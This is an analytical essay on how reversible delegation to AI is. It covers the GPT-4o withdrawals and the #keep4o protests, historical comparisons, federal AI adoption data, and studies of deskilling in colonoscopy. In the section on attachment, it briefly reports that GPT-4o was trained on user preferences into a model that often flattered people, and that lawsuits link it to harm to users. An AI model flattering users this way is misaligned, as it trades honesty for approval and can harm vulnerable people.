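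The protest began within hours. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said subscribers to the $20-a-month plan would get GPT-4o back, and by 12 August it was available on every paid plan, though people on the free plan did not get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people depended on for their work, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

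In late October Altman said GPT-4o would stay available to paying adults, at least for now. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, saying that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026), more than 21,000 people signed a petition, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. In May the #Keep4o Community (2026) asked OpenAI to offer GPT-4o as a paid extra, and said the company had never replied to it.

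OpenAI did not say how many people 0.1 per cent was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put it at about 100,000, while a Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, put it at possibly hundreds of thousands. The #keep4o movement objected in its *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) that most of the people in OpenAI's calculation had free accounts and could not have chosen GPT-4o. This is a fair point, but the share is still small when free accounts are excluded. If 5 per cent of users were paying, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice.

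### What the protesters wrote

Two studies analysed posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two people coded every post for signs of dependence. About 13 per cent of posts described practical dependence, such as a business built around the model's way of working. About 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment, and 6 per cent showed both. Most posts fitted none of the study's categories.

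Lai also asked what turned private disappointment into a campaign about rights. The language of rights or consent appeared in 15 per cent of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice, and in 52 per cent of those that described the change as forced or imposed. Lai describes the result as suggestive, although the movement's press release presented it as proof that taking away choice had caused the revolt. The higher figure comes from only 31 posts, and people who write that something was forced on them are probably already inclined to talk about rights.

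Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and includes 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. About 93 per cent of the posts were clear enough to classify, and Wu assigned each of these to one main theme where possible.

| Main theme | Share of classified posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and whether to trust it | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
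| Collective action | 10.9% |
| User rights and AI governance | 9.7% |
| What made GPT-4o distinctive | 9.5% |
| Changes to how the model behaved | 7.9% |
| How OpenAI handled the transition | 6.7% |
| Alternatives | 2.3% |
| No clear theme | 22.8% |

By this count, people wrote about petitions, rights and OpenAI's conduct at least as much as about the model itself. In 46 per cent of the posts that made a specific demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. In 42 per cent they asked for continued access, and in only 1 per cent for compensation or a similar remedy.

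These percentages are uncertain. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify the posts, and has so far published checks on only one part of the coding, based on 200 posts and one human reader. The study may also not be independent of the protesters, because in May the #Keep4o Community had published an analysis of the same number of posts from the same months. That analysis found 2,551 posts complaining that no other model was an adequate replacement, whereas Wu found 6,448, so the totals evidently depend heavily on how the coder defines each category.

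Neither study can show what ChatGPT's users in general thought, because people who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change had no reason to use the hashtag. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so Wu's 6,270 accounts amount to fewer than one in 100,000. According to Futurism's *What Obsession?*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described users as polarised, with some loving GPT-4o and others firmly preferring GPT-5.

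Lai's figure of 27 per cent for emotional attachment to GPT-4o is a share of posts, not of users or protesters, and ten accounts wrote 28 per cent of the posts. The share also varies with who is posting. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, examined 150 posts from the first two days and found attachment in 78 per cent of the Japanese ones and 38 per cent of the English ones. The posts do establish that several thousand people cared enough to campaign, and they record what those people chose to say in public.

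### Attachment as a kind of reliance

Someone who used GPT-4o to write advertisements relied on it much as the Pentagon's staff relied on Claude, and also had to get used to a new model. If the new model is better, the user may be glad of the change after a few weeks.

Emotional attachment works differently. One user in Lai's sample had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". No other model could be a substitute for this person, so OpenAI could not make switching easier by improving GPT-5. Lai explains the protest partly through the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between two responses to dissatisfaction, exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Someone who wants a writing tool can move to a competitor, but someone who believes their companion exists only in one company's model cannot, so they complain. The rarity of posts about alternatives fits this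 explanation, although people who had happily switched to a competitor would mostly have stopped posting.

OpenAI had helped to create the attachment. It showed users millions of pairs of answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their preferences, according to the Wall Street Journal. This produced a model that people enjoyed talking to and that often flattered them. Much of what GPT-4o's defenders valued was how it made them feel, whereas enrollees who defend private Medicare insurers can point to dental care or lower charges.

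That quality also seems to have harmed some people. By February 2026 a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns, and at least one who had killed somebody else. But a 42-year-old marketer told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, so the same model may have harmed some users and helped others. Users' determination to keep an AI system is therefore weak evidence that it is good for them, and an official who judged its value by the strength of the protest could make a serious mistake.

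Naito argues that attachment shortens the time a company or regulator has to change a system, because each later change will feel to users like losing a companion. The events of August 2025 support this, but those of February 2026 count against it, since OpenAI removed the model even though its remaining users were probably the most attached.

### Why the second withdrawal held

Several things had changed between the two attempts.

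| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Replacement | GPT-5, faulty on its first day | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth |
| Who was using GPT-4o | Most users, by default | Paying users who selected it |
| Posts under #keep4o | A sharp peak | The highest level in Wu's data |
| Result | OpenAI restored it within days | OpenAI did not restore it |

Notice is the weakest of the explanations. If two weeks' warning had calmed people, there should have been less protest in February than in August, but Wu found more. The warning gave the movement time to appeal to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, and to plan a mass cancellation of subscriptions. Many users also thought 15 days broke Altman's promise. Notice may still have reduced the harm, since people could finish projects and save conversations. Business customers got more notice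 and could use GPT-4o inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The availability of a closer substitute explains more, at least for most users. GPT-5 made a poor first impression because the software that chose between its versions broke on launch day, and Altman admitted that this had made it seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison 2025). OpenAI then designed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 partly in response to the complaints, and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot was. Most people who could still choose GPT-4o stopped doing so, which suggests that they found the newer models good enough.

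The protesters did not, and many described GPT-5.2 as cold. In a survey run by the movement, every respondent who had tried it said it failed to meet their accessibility needs. This unanimity suggests that the survey mostly reached committed supporters.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that later models were less empathetic than GPT-4o. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, ran each one five times on GPT-4o and two later models, and had an AI system score the replies. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis, but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. Keeman and Keeman sell the scoring tool, and they did not test GPT-5.2. A scripted conversation of ten messages also cannot reproduce a relationship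 built over a year.

If this result is right, it weakens the case that the substitute was the deciding factor. GPT-5-mini belongs to the generation OpenAI launched in August 2025, so a model about as empathetic as GPT-4o by this measure was already available when the first withdrawal failed.

The evidence best supports the third explanation, that far fewer people were still using GPT-4o. The protest was louder in February, but OpenAI had less to lose by ignoring it. If 100,000 subscribers had each cancelled a $20 plan, OpenAI would have lost $2 million a month, and a company of its size could have absorbed even five times that. In August, it had taken the model away from most of its users at once, without knowing how many would leave.

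The 0.1 per cent figure partly reflects OpenAI's own decisions. The company restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, who had to select it from a secondary menu for each new chat, and from September it switched some sensitive conversations to other models whatever the user had chosen. Still, the six months in which both models were available probably mattered more than the 15 days' notice. People who could adapt did so at their own pace, and the remaining users were too few to force a second reversal.

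OpenAI also had a stronger reason to persist with the withdrawal. Officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring GPT-4o partly because they found its harmful effects difficult to contain, according to people who spoke to the Journal. The lawsuits made keeping the model expensive, and subscriptions could not offset the cost. With only two withdrawals to compare, and many differences between them, nobody can say whether the smaller group of users would have been enough for the withdrawal to succeed without this pressure.

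OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, about four months after launching it, so users who had chosen it to replace GPT-4o had to switch again.

### If the users could vote

Suppose a government wanted to withdraw an AI adviser that helped 20 million people with benefits, tax and housing. How it did so would matter even more than it did for OpenAI. If it removed the adviser overnight, as OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August, all 20 million would notice and could blame the minister responsible. If it first introduced a replacement and waited until only 0.1 per cent still used the old system, the withdrawal would affect 20,000 people. They would seldom decide a national election, although they might attract sympathy if many were disabled or isolated.

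They would probably have a stronger ally than GPT-4o's users had, because a contractor that earned money from the public adviser would want to keep it and could rally its users, as the Medicare insurers do. OpenAI both supplied GPT-4o and wanted to retire it, so no company had a reason to pay for the campaign.

Users of a public adviser would also have more legal options than OpenAI's customers, to whom the company owed only what its contracts and consumer law required. The #keep4o movement tried to use consumer law, and its *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026) includes a complaint template. People who relied on a public adviser might be able to make the government justify its decision in court, though the DACA rulings suggest that they would win a better explanation and some delay, not a right to keep the system.

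However, they would find it harder to leave. A dissatisfied ChatGPT subscriber can cancel and pay a competitor, but no competitor can give official advice on a benefit claim, so more of them would have to rely on complaints and votes. How strongly they felt would depend on what the system did. People are unlikely to grow fond of software that only calculates a payment, but a lonely person might grow fond of an adviser that talks patiently with them every week.

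A direct vote on removal would raise the question of who should take part. Those who still chose GPT-4o in February 2026 would surely have voted to keep it. A vote open to everyone with a ChatGPT account might have favored removal, or drawn very few voters, since most had already switched to other models. Neither electorate would have given much weight to the families suing OpenAI.

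## How quickly reversal became costly in each case

GPT-4o was 15 months old when its users first organised to keep it, while Britain had been in the European Communities and then the EU for 43 years when its voters chose to leave. If reliance on AI builds up faster than on earlier arrangements, intervals like these should show it, but they are easy to misread.

| Who delegated what to whom | Began | Resistance or replacement cost first seen | Who resisted | How long reversal took | What was reversed |
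|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain gave EU bodies power over trade, farming and product rules | January 1973 | 2016 (43 years), though Pierson inferred high costs by 1994 | Businesses, legal scholars and some MPs, over repealing EU law | 4½ years from vote to end of transition | Whole task, but Britain kept most of the rules |
| US government pays private insurers to cover Medicare members | 1985 | 1996 (11 years) | Insurers and local members of Congress | Nobody has tried to end it | Nothing |
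| Congress gave a board control of air routes and fares | 1938 | 1938 (at once) | Most airlines and their unions | Over 3 years from hearings to Act, 6 more to close the board | Whole task |
| US homeland security department protected some immigrants from deportation (DACA), running the policy itself | June 2012 | September 2017 (5 years) | Recipients, a university and several states | Unfinished after 9 years | Nothing outright, though a court closed it to newcomers |
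| Michigan agency let software make fraud findings | October 2013 | None seen for the automatic findings | Nobody organised, though the state fought compensation | 4 months from first lawsuit, and about 4 years to replace the software | Method in 2015, agent in 2026 |
| Pentagon gave Claude analysis, planning and programming work | July 2025 contract | March 2026 (8 months) | Staff and contractors by delay, Anthropic in court | About 7 months | Agent |
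| ChatGPT users gave GPT-4o writing and advice, and some sought company | May 2024 | August 2025 (15 months) | Users | 6 months, over two attempts | Agent |

### Why the first attempt gives the wrong date

Most of the dates in the third column record when somebody first tried to change the arrangement. Reversal may have become costly long before then, because there is little evidence of the cost until someone attempts it. Each interval is therefore an upper limit on how long reversal took to become costly.

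Suppose two systems both become hard to remove after one year, but a government tries to remove one after 15 months and the other after 20 years. A table like this one would show intervals of 15 months and 20 years, even though reliance grew equally fast in both.

This particularly distorts the comparison with AI. For a model released in 2024, the observed interval can't be longer than three years, however slowly people came to rely on it, so the AI cases would look quick even if AI made no difference.

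Other evidence sometimes narrows the range. In Maryland, the constituency for Medicare's private plans took about two years to form rather than eleven, not much longer than GPT-4o's took. Ending DACA must have become difficult at some point between the first approvals and the lawsuits of 2017, since the government easily cancelled the similar programme for parents before anyone had enrolled. The airlines had lobbied for their regulator before it existed, so there was no delay before reversal became difficult.

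No comparable record exists for Claude or GPT-4o. To pinpoint when reversal became hard, someone would have needed to count each month how many Pentagon workflows depended on Claude, or how many people had built a business or a friendship around GPT-4o.

### Agent, method and task

The times in the fifth column are also hard to compare, because the reversals differed in size. The Pentagon and OpenAI each replaced one AI model with others, which is the smallest of the three degrees of reversal. Michigan gave up a method when it stopped letting software make fraud findings by itself, though staff kept applying much the same rules. Britain took back a whole task. The Pentagon never tried to return Claude's work to people, so the figures of seven months for Claude and four and a half years for the EU don't show that AI is easier to leave.

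Congress also ended a whole task, but no public body had to take over the Board's main work because airlines could choose their own routes and fares. Britain, by contrast, needed rules on chemicals and aircraft parts from its first day outside the EU, and the quickest way to get them was to copy the EU's rules.

In Medicare, the smallest degree of reversal happens all the time, as when members change insurers or insurers leave counties. Ending private plans altogether should be easier than most reversals of that size, since traditional Medicare still operates and covers 45 per cent of those eligible. Congress has never attempted it, so a working alternative is evidently not enough. DACA had no outside agent to replace, so the department could only narrow the policy or end it.

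In these seven cases, an arrangement's age does little to predict how hard it is to reverse. Congress voted to abolish a 40-year-old airline regulator, while DACA was five years old when the government tried to end it and has survived for nine more. Whether opponents can block the change seems to matter more. Medicare's insurers had allies in Congress, and DACA's recipients could go to court. Opponents had less power in other cases: Pentagon staff were under orders, the airlines were divided, and by February 2026 GPT-4o had too few users to hurt OpenAI by leaving. The other EU members could have vetoed a change to Britain's terms but not its departure. All seven cases fit this pattern, but they are too few to prove it.

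### Whether AI shortens the interval

The cases are few and their dates uncertain, so it is more useful to ask whether AI strengthens the causes of increasing returns. Brian Arthur identified four causes: set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations.

Employees can start using AI with little setup, even where their organisation has no AI programme. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, a report for the polling company Gallup, points out that a government analyst can draft a report with a chatbot without much help from IT staff. In late 2025 only 37 per cent of US public employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy. An office may thus come to rely on AI before any official has decided to delegate anything, and without leaving a record. Britain also lacked records of free movement, because it had required no registration.

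The tools that need the least preparation have also spread fastest. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 11 agencies. Their uses of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, rose from 32 to 282 in a year, while their total AI uses roughly doubled.

Low set-up costs bring in users sooner, but they also tie each user down less, because in Arthur's account high set-up costs discourage people from leaving. Someone who took up a chatbot in an afternoon can often switch to another just as quickly.

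Systems built for a particular agency are different. The Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that contractors helped to develop 72 per cent of the AI uses in full operation for which agencies gave details. Of the projects not yet in operation, agencies had developed about half themselves. Brookings suggests that agencies may be able to build a prototype but need a company to run it at scale. If so, a company tends to gain revenue it wants to protect at about the same time as the system gets its first real users.

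Quick learning should also shorten the interval, because people miss a tool sooner if they become good with it sooner. How quickly they learn depends heavily on their managers. In public organisations that had adopted AI, Makridis found that 65 per cent of employees with supportive managers used it at least several times a week, compared with 37 per cent of those whose managers gave little support. Many people with access never start, because they cannot see how the tools apply to their work. Training is often missing as well. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2024 union survey in which 92 per cent of Australian public servants said they had received none on AI. Much of what people learn is useful with any model, so it ties them more to AI than to one supplier.

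Links between systems once took years to build. In June 1959 the US Veterans' Administration and the Treasury were still planning to connect their computers. By October 1962, according to testimony in the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Use of Electronic Data Processing Equipment* (1962), magnetic tapes from the veterans' benefit system went to a Treasury system in Chicago that printed the cheques, then to a third system in Washington that recorded the payments. The Treasury had also begun to process postal money orders on its cheque-handling equipment. So after three years, an official who wanted to replace one of these computers had to consider the others.

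AI could make such links much quicker to build. The agencies of 1962 had to agree exactly how to arrange the data on a tape, whereas a language model can usually read a document whatever its layout. But the same flexibility makes it easier to replace one model with another. Better models also do not remove the delays caused by official procedures. The OECD reports that public bodies may wait months for permission to share data with one another, and that many of their systems still cannot exchange it.

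Three US administrations in a row have told agencies to adopt AI, so a cautious official has good reason to plan for everyone using it. Expectations inside the agencies are more mixed. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) examines the Department of Government Efficiency, which promoted AI in 2025 while the government cut about 250,000 jobs. Employees came to see AI as a threat to their livelihoods, and some may have quietly obstructed trials. Many of the technologists promoting AI had appointments of only a few years, so employees could expect to outlast them and had little reason to reorganise their work around a tool that might go away.

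On balance, these conditions suggest that AI should gain users faster than earlier systems did, but they give less reason to expect that each user will find it hard to switch models.

### The pace of adoption in government

The US government publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses, excluding those of the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the latest total as 3,611, up 105 per cent from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings puts the increase at 69 per cent. The percentages differ because they are based on different totals for 2024, when FedScoop counted 2,133 uses in the inventory. The 2023 inventory listed roughly 700.

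Some of this growth comes from better reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found that NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects. Without NASA, the increase from the higher 2024 total is about 51 per cent.

Many of the listed uses are also at an early stage. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or were piloting about half of them (1,818). Brookings found that nearly 60 per cent of those whose stage is known had not got beyond a pilot. The OECD cites a similar share for Europe, where 58 per cent of almost 1,500 public-sector uses collected by the European Commission were still planned, in development or on trial.

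The federal government had 524 computers in June 1960 and an estimated 1,006 two years later, according to the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service, growth of about 39 per cent a year. By 1975 it had more than 8,000, according to the National Bureau of Standards' *Computers in the Federal Government*, so growth over those 13 years averaged about 17 per cent a year. AI uses are multiplying somewhat faster than computers did in the early 1960s, and may slow down in the same way. The comparison is rough, because one computer in 1962 might process a whole department's bills, while one AI use might be a single office's chatbot.

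Surveys of employees allow a better comparison, because they count people. In a Census Bureau survey from October 1984, 29.9 per cent of men and 46.3 per cent of women in public administration used a computer directly at work, or 36 per cent overall (Kominski 1988, *Computer Use in the United States*). In the same survey nine years later, 73.4 per cent of public service workers did (Kusmin, *Computer Use by Rural Workers is Rapidly Increasing*). For AI, Makridis gives the share of public employees who use it at least a few times a year, and Smart Cities Dive gives the earlier figure for those who use it several times a week or more.

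| US public employees who used | First survey | Later survey | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer at work | 36% (October 1984) | 73% (October 1993) | 4 points |
| AI, at least a few times a year | 17% (spring 2023) | 43% (late 2025) | 10 points |
| AI, several times a week or more | 10% (2023) | 21% (late 2025) | 4 points |

By the looser measure AI is spreading more than twice as fast as computers did, and by the stricter one at about the same speed. The looser measure probably overstates AI's relative speed, because few people in 1984 would have used an office computer only a few times a year. Most who had one needed it for their regular work. But computers had been in government for 33 years by the time of the first survey, since the Census Bureau bought its first Univac in 1951, while chatbots like ChatGPT had been available for about three years when 43 per cent of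 public employees were using AI. Adoption has continued since then. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 32 per cent of all US employees used AI several times a week or more in August 2026. In late 2025 the figure was 25 per cent in private companies and 21 per cent in the public sector.

### Access, use and having no alternative

Adoption figures are little help in judging how hard AI would be to take back unless they distinguish between people who have access to it, people who use it, and people who could not work without it. Access has spread furthest. More than three quarters of large federal agencies have given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to an official quoted by FedScoop. Regular use is much lower, and nobody seems to have surveyed how many offices have no working alternative.

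If an agency gave a chatbot to 10,000 people, about 4,300 would use it at least occasionally and 2,100 several times a week, at the rates for late 2025. If one in ten of those regular users could no longer do their work any other way, withdrawing the chatbot might draw complaints from 2,100 people but would stop the work of only 210. Political resistance to reversal depends mainly on the number of regular users, and practical disruption on the number who can't work without the chatbot. The disruption could still be serious if those 210 people approve everyone else's payments.

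Agencies had already retired about 325 of the AI uses in the 2025 inventory, or about 9 per cent, FedScoop reports. These retirements attracted far less attention than the Pentagon's removal of Claude, and they suggest that ending a small AI project is often easy. The total does not separate tools replaced by newer ones from work returned to staff.

Agencies had until April 2026 to bring their "high-impact" uses, those that serve as the main basis for consequential decisions, up to minimum standards of risk management or end them. Around that time several agencies revised their inventories, in some cases removing the high-impact label. They may have been correcting mistakes, but relabelling a system also lets an agency keep it without meeting the standards, which the agency would have less reason to do if the system were easy to give up. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact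 systems in operation lacked some of the required information on how the agency was managing their risks.

### When the model changes every few months

AI models may not last long enough for anyone to rely heavily on a particular one. Brookings warns that a pilot an agency starts today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale. Agencies begin planning their budgets a year and a half before the money becomes available. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 after about four months, so an agency on that schedule could have planned for a model that was withdrawn before the funds arrived. A supplier also has little reason to design its products around a model it expects to replace within months.

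This weakens adaptive expectations about particular models, but reliance on AI in general can grow at the same time. Pierson's urn of coloured balls can illustrate this. Suppose an office does 100 jobs with each of six models in turn, and after each job adds a ball to two urns. The colour of the ball in the first urn shows which model did the job, and the colour in the second shows whether AI or a person did it. The first urn ends up with 100 balls of each of six colours, so no model has a lead. The second has 600 balls for AI. The office could easily drop any of the six models, but might still find it very hard to go back to working without AI.

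Rapid replacement may also slow the second process. An office that has had to rebuild its workflows twice in a year may keep the old procedure running, and a pilot that never reaches full scale leaves the previous method in place. A large share of projects are still pilots, which is consistent with this, though shortages of skills and data are part of the reason.

The evidence that AI makes delegation hard to reverse sooner is therefore strongest for users' objections, which appeared within 15 months in both cases involving modern AI models. There is almost no evidence about how long it takes before no working alternative remains. Agencies could begin to provide it if the federal inventory recorded, for each retired use, whether another model or a staff member took over the work.

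## Whether reliance on AI is harder to undo

An office can come to rely on a tool within weeks and still give it up easily, so the speed at which reliance forms doesn't show how hard it is to undo. The reason most specific to AI for expecting difficulty is that people may lose the skills they need to take the work back. Earlier delegations could have a similar effect when the staff who knew the work left. AI can also take over the thinking in a job while the person who used to do it stays, so an office could keep all its staff and still be unable to do the work without AI.

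Researchers have tested for this loss of skill directly, mostly in medicine, and their results conflict. The claim that delegation and lost skill reinforce each other rests on mathematical models that nobody has yet fitted to real behaviour. Warnings that whole societies may become unable to give up AI rest mainly on analogies with earlier industries and governments. Some of the evidence that AI is easy to stop using is firmer, but it mostly concerns switching between AI systems rather than giving up AI.

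### A drop in detection at four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

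Four Polish clinics installed such software in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the days without AI to see how doctors performed once they were used to having help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* compares 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

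The share of patients in whom the doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The margin of error on that six-point fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before, but these are rare enough that a moderate change could have gone undetected.

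The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors with more patients may have looked less carefully. The fall was also largest in the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

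On days when the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before it was introduced. The difference could be due to chance, but AI usually raises the detection rate. Perhaps the doctors had become less attentive even with the software running, or perhaps the workload was lowering the rate whether or not the software was on. The study had no comparison group of similar clinics that never installed AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

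Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had nearly 28 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had to decide without AI's help. Doctors can probably regain concentration much faster than lost knowledge.

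The study attracted wide attention partly because there was so little similar evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it and found only this study.

### A Norwegian trial that removed the software

A larger trial has since tested how doctors perform after AI is removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not require laboratory results.

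| Examinations that found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the trial was large enough to make a drop as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely, although the two studies used different measures. Three of the six experienced doctors found fewer polyps than before, and three found more.

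Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm may therefore fade once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian design is the closer match for revocation, since an organisation that gives up AI wants to know how its staff will perform afterwards.

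The result is still only moderately reassuring. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, in which case losing it would not have hurt their performance. The seven less experienced doctors were still learning, and the practice they gained over roughly two years could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed no more than 25 examinations each in the final phase.

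Other research on colonoscopy tends to support this. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after the software was introduced, and the doctors who were already good at it improved faster. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called it a reassuring signal, but doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later independent work than those trained conventionally, but they studied only six doctors.

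In a survey of American health workers reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried that they would lose skills by relying too much on AI. Lenharo also describes signs of skill loss among software engineers. But the survey measures only clinicians' fears, and the best current evidence on what happens after AI is withdrawn suggests that experienced people recover.

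### Skills that nobody learns

A more lasting loss could come from staff turnover. Suppose a benefits office has 100 caseworkers who can all decide a claim alone, and 8 per cent of them leave each year. If their replacements learn only to check an AI system's decisions, 43 caseworkers who can decide a claim alone will remain after ten years and 19 after twenty, even if none of them forgets how. The colonoscopy studies were far too short to detect this kind of loss, and they mostly examined people who had already learned the skill.

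Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked how hospitals should train the next generation and observed that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is not there (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, is less worried. He told the same audience that he once feared surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would be helpless when something went wrong, because they had never learned to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years on, he said, surgeons can treat many of those complications with the newer methods, so they no longer need the old skill.

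Chehade makes a good case that losing a skill isn't always a harm. Few people regret that clerks can no longer add long columns of figures in their heads. But his surgical example depends on surgeons having kept the new technology. If a hospital had to stop using keyhole surgery, it would badly need people who could open an abdomen. Losing a skill can be harmless for decades and still make revocation very difficult, so an organisation may not notice that revocation is getting harder.

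### A model of delegation and forgetting

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model mathematically how such a loss could reinforce itself. Their model describes one person who does many similar tasks and hands some of them to an AI system. It assumes that the person's skill improves with practice and decays without it, and that the person delegates more whenever the AI appears to do better work.

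Let *s* be the person's skill and *a* the AI's skill, each between 0 and 1, and let *d* be the share of tasks the person delegates. The error in a piece of work is the square of the distance from perfect skill, so it is (1 − *s*)² for the person and (1 − *a*)² for the AI. With the settings that Huang and Vishnoi use in most of their illustrations, the two quantities change over time at these rates:

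- skill: *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) − 2*ds*]
- delegation: 3*d*(1 − *d*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first line, the square brackets contain learning minus forgetting. A person learns faster when they do more of the work and have more left to learn, and forgets faster when they delegate more and have more to lose. In the second line, they contain the person's error minus the AI's, so delegation rises when the AI is better than the person and falls when it is worse. The terms outside the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

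Suppose someone starts with a skill of 0.6 and delegates 30 per cent of the work. Their error is 0.16. If the AI has a skill of 0.5, its error is 0.25, so the person sees that it does worse and begins to delegate less. If the AI's skill is 0.8, its error is 0.04, so the person delegates more. Solving the equations step by step gives roughly these results.

| Time | Skill (weaker AI, 0.5) | Share delegated | Skill (stronger AI, 0.8) | Share delegated |
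|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 30% | 0.60 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 21% | 0.51 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 12% | 0.32 | 86% |
| In the long run | 1 | 0% | 0 | 100% |

The units of time are arbitrary and could be months or years. With the stronger AI, the person delegates because the AI is better, practises less, becomes worse, and then has even more reason to delegate. This is increasing returns in Pierson's sense, with two possible end states, a pattern he suspected was common in politics.

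People who start with enough skill and little enough delegation end up fully skilled, and the rest end up fully dependent. The boundary between the two groups depends on the AI, and two people who start close together on opposite sides of it will drift far apart. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a more capable AI moves the boundary so that more people start on the dependent side. Beginners are most at risk, because even modest delegation can stop them from learning.

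Under the same equations, recovery takes longer the later the stronger AI is withdrawn. If the person lost access at time 4, when their skill had fallen to 0.32, they would practise on every task and need about 2.2 units of time to return to 0.6. If they lost access only after their skill had fallen to 0.01, recovery would take about 6.5 units.

A fixed rule would prevent the collapse, which happens in the model because people can adjust how much they delegate in response to recent results. If an employer required staff to do 70 per cent of tasks themselves, whatever the AI's quality, skill in this example would settle at about 0.54 with either system. However, staff would make more errors than the stronger AI on most of their work.

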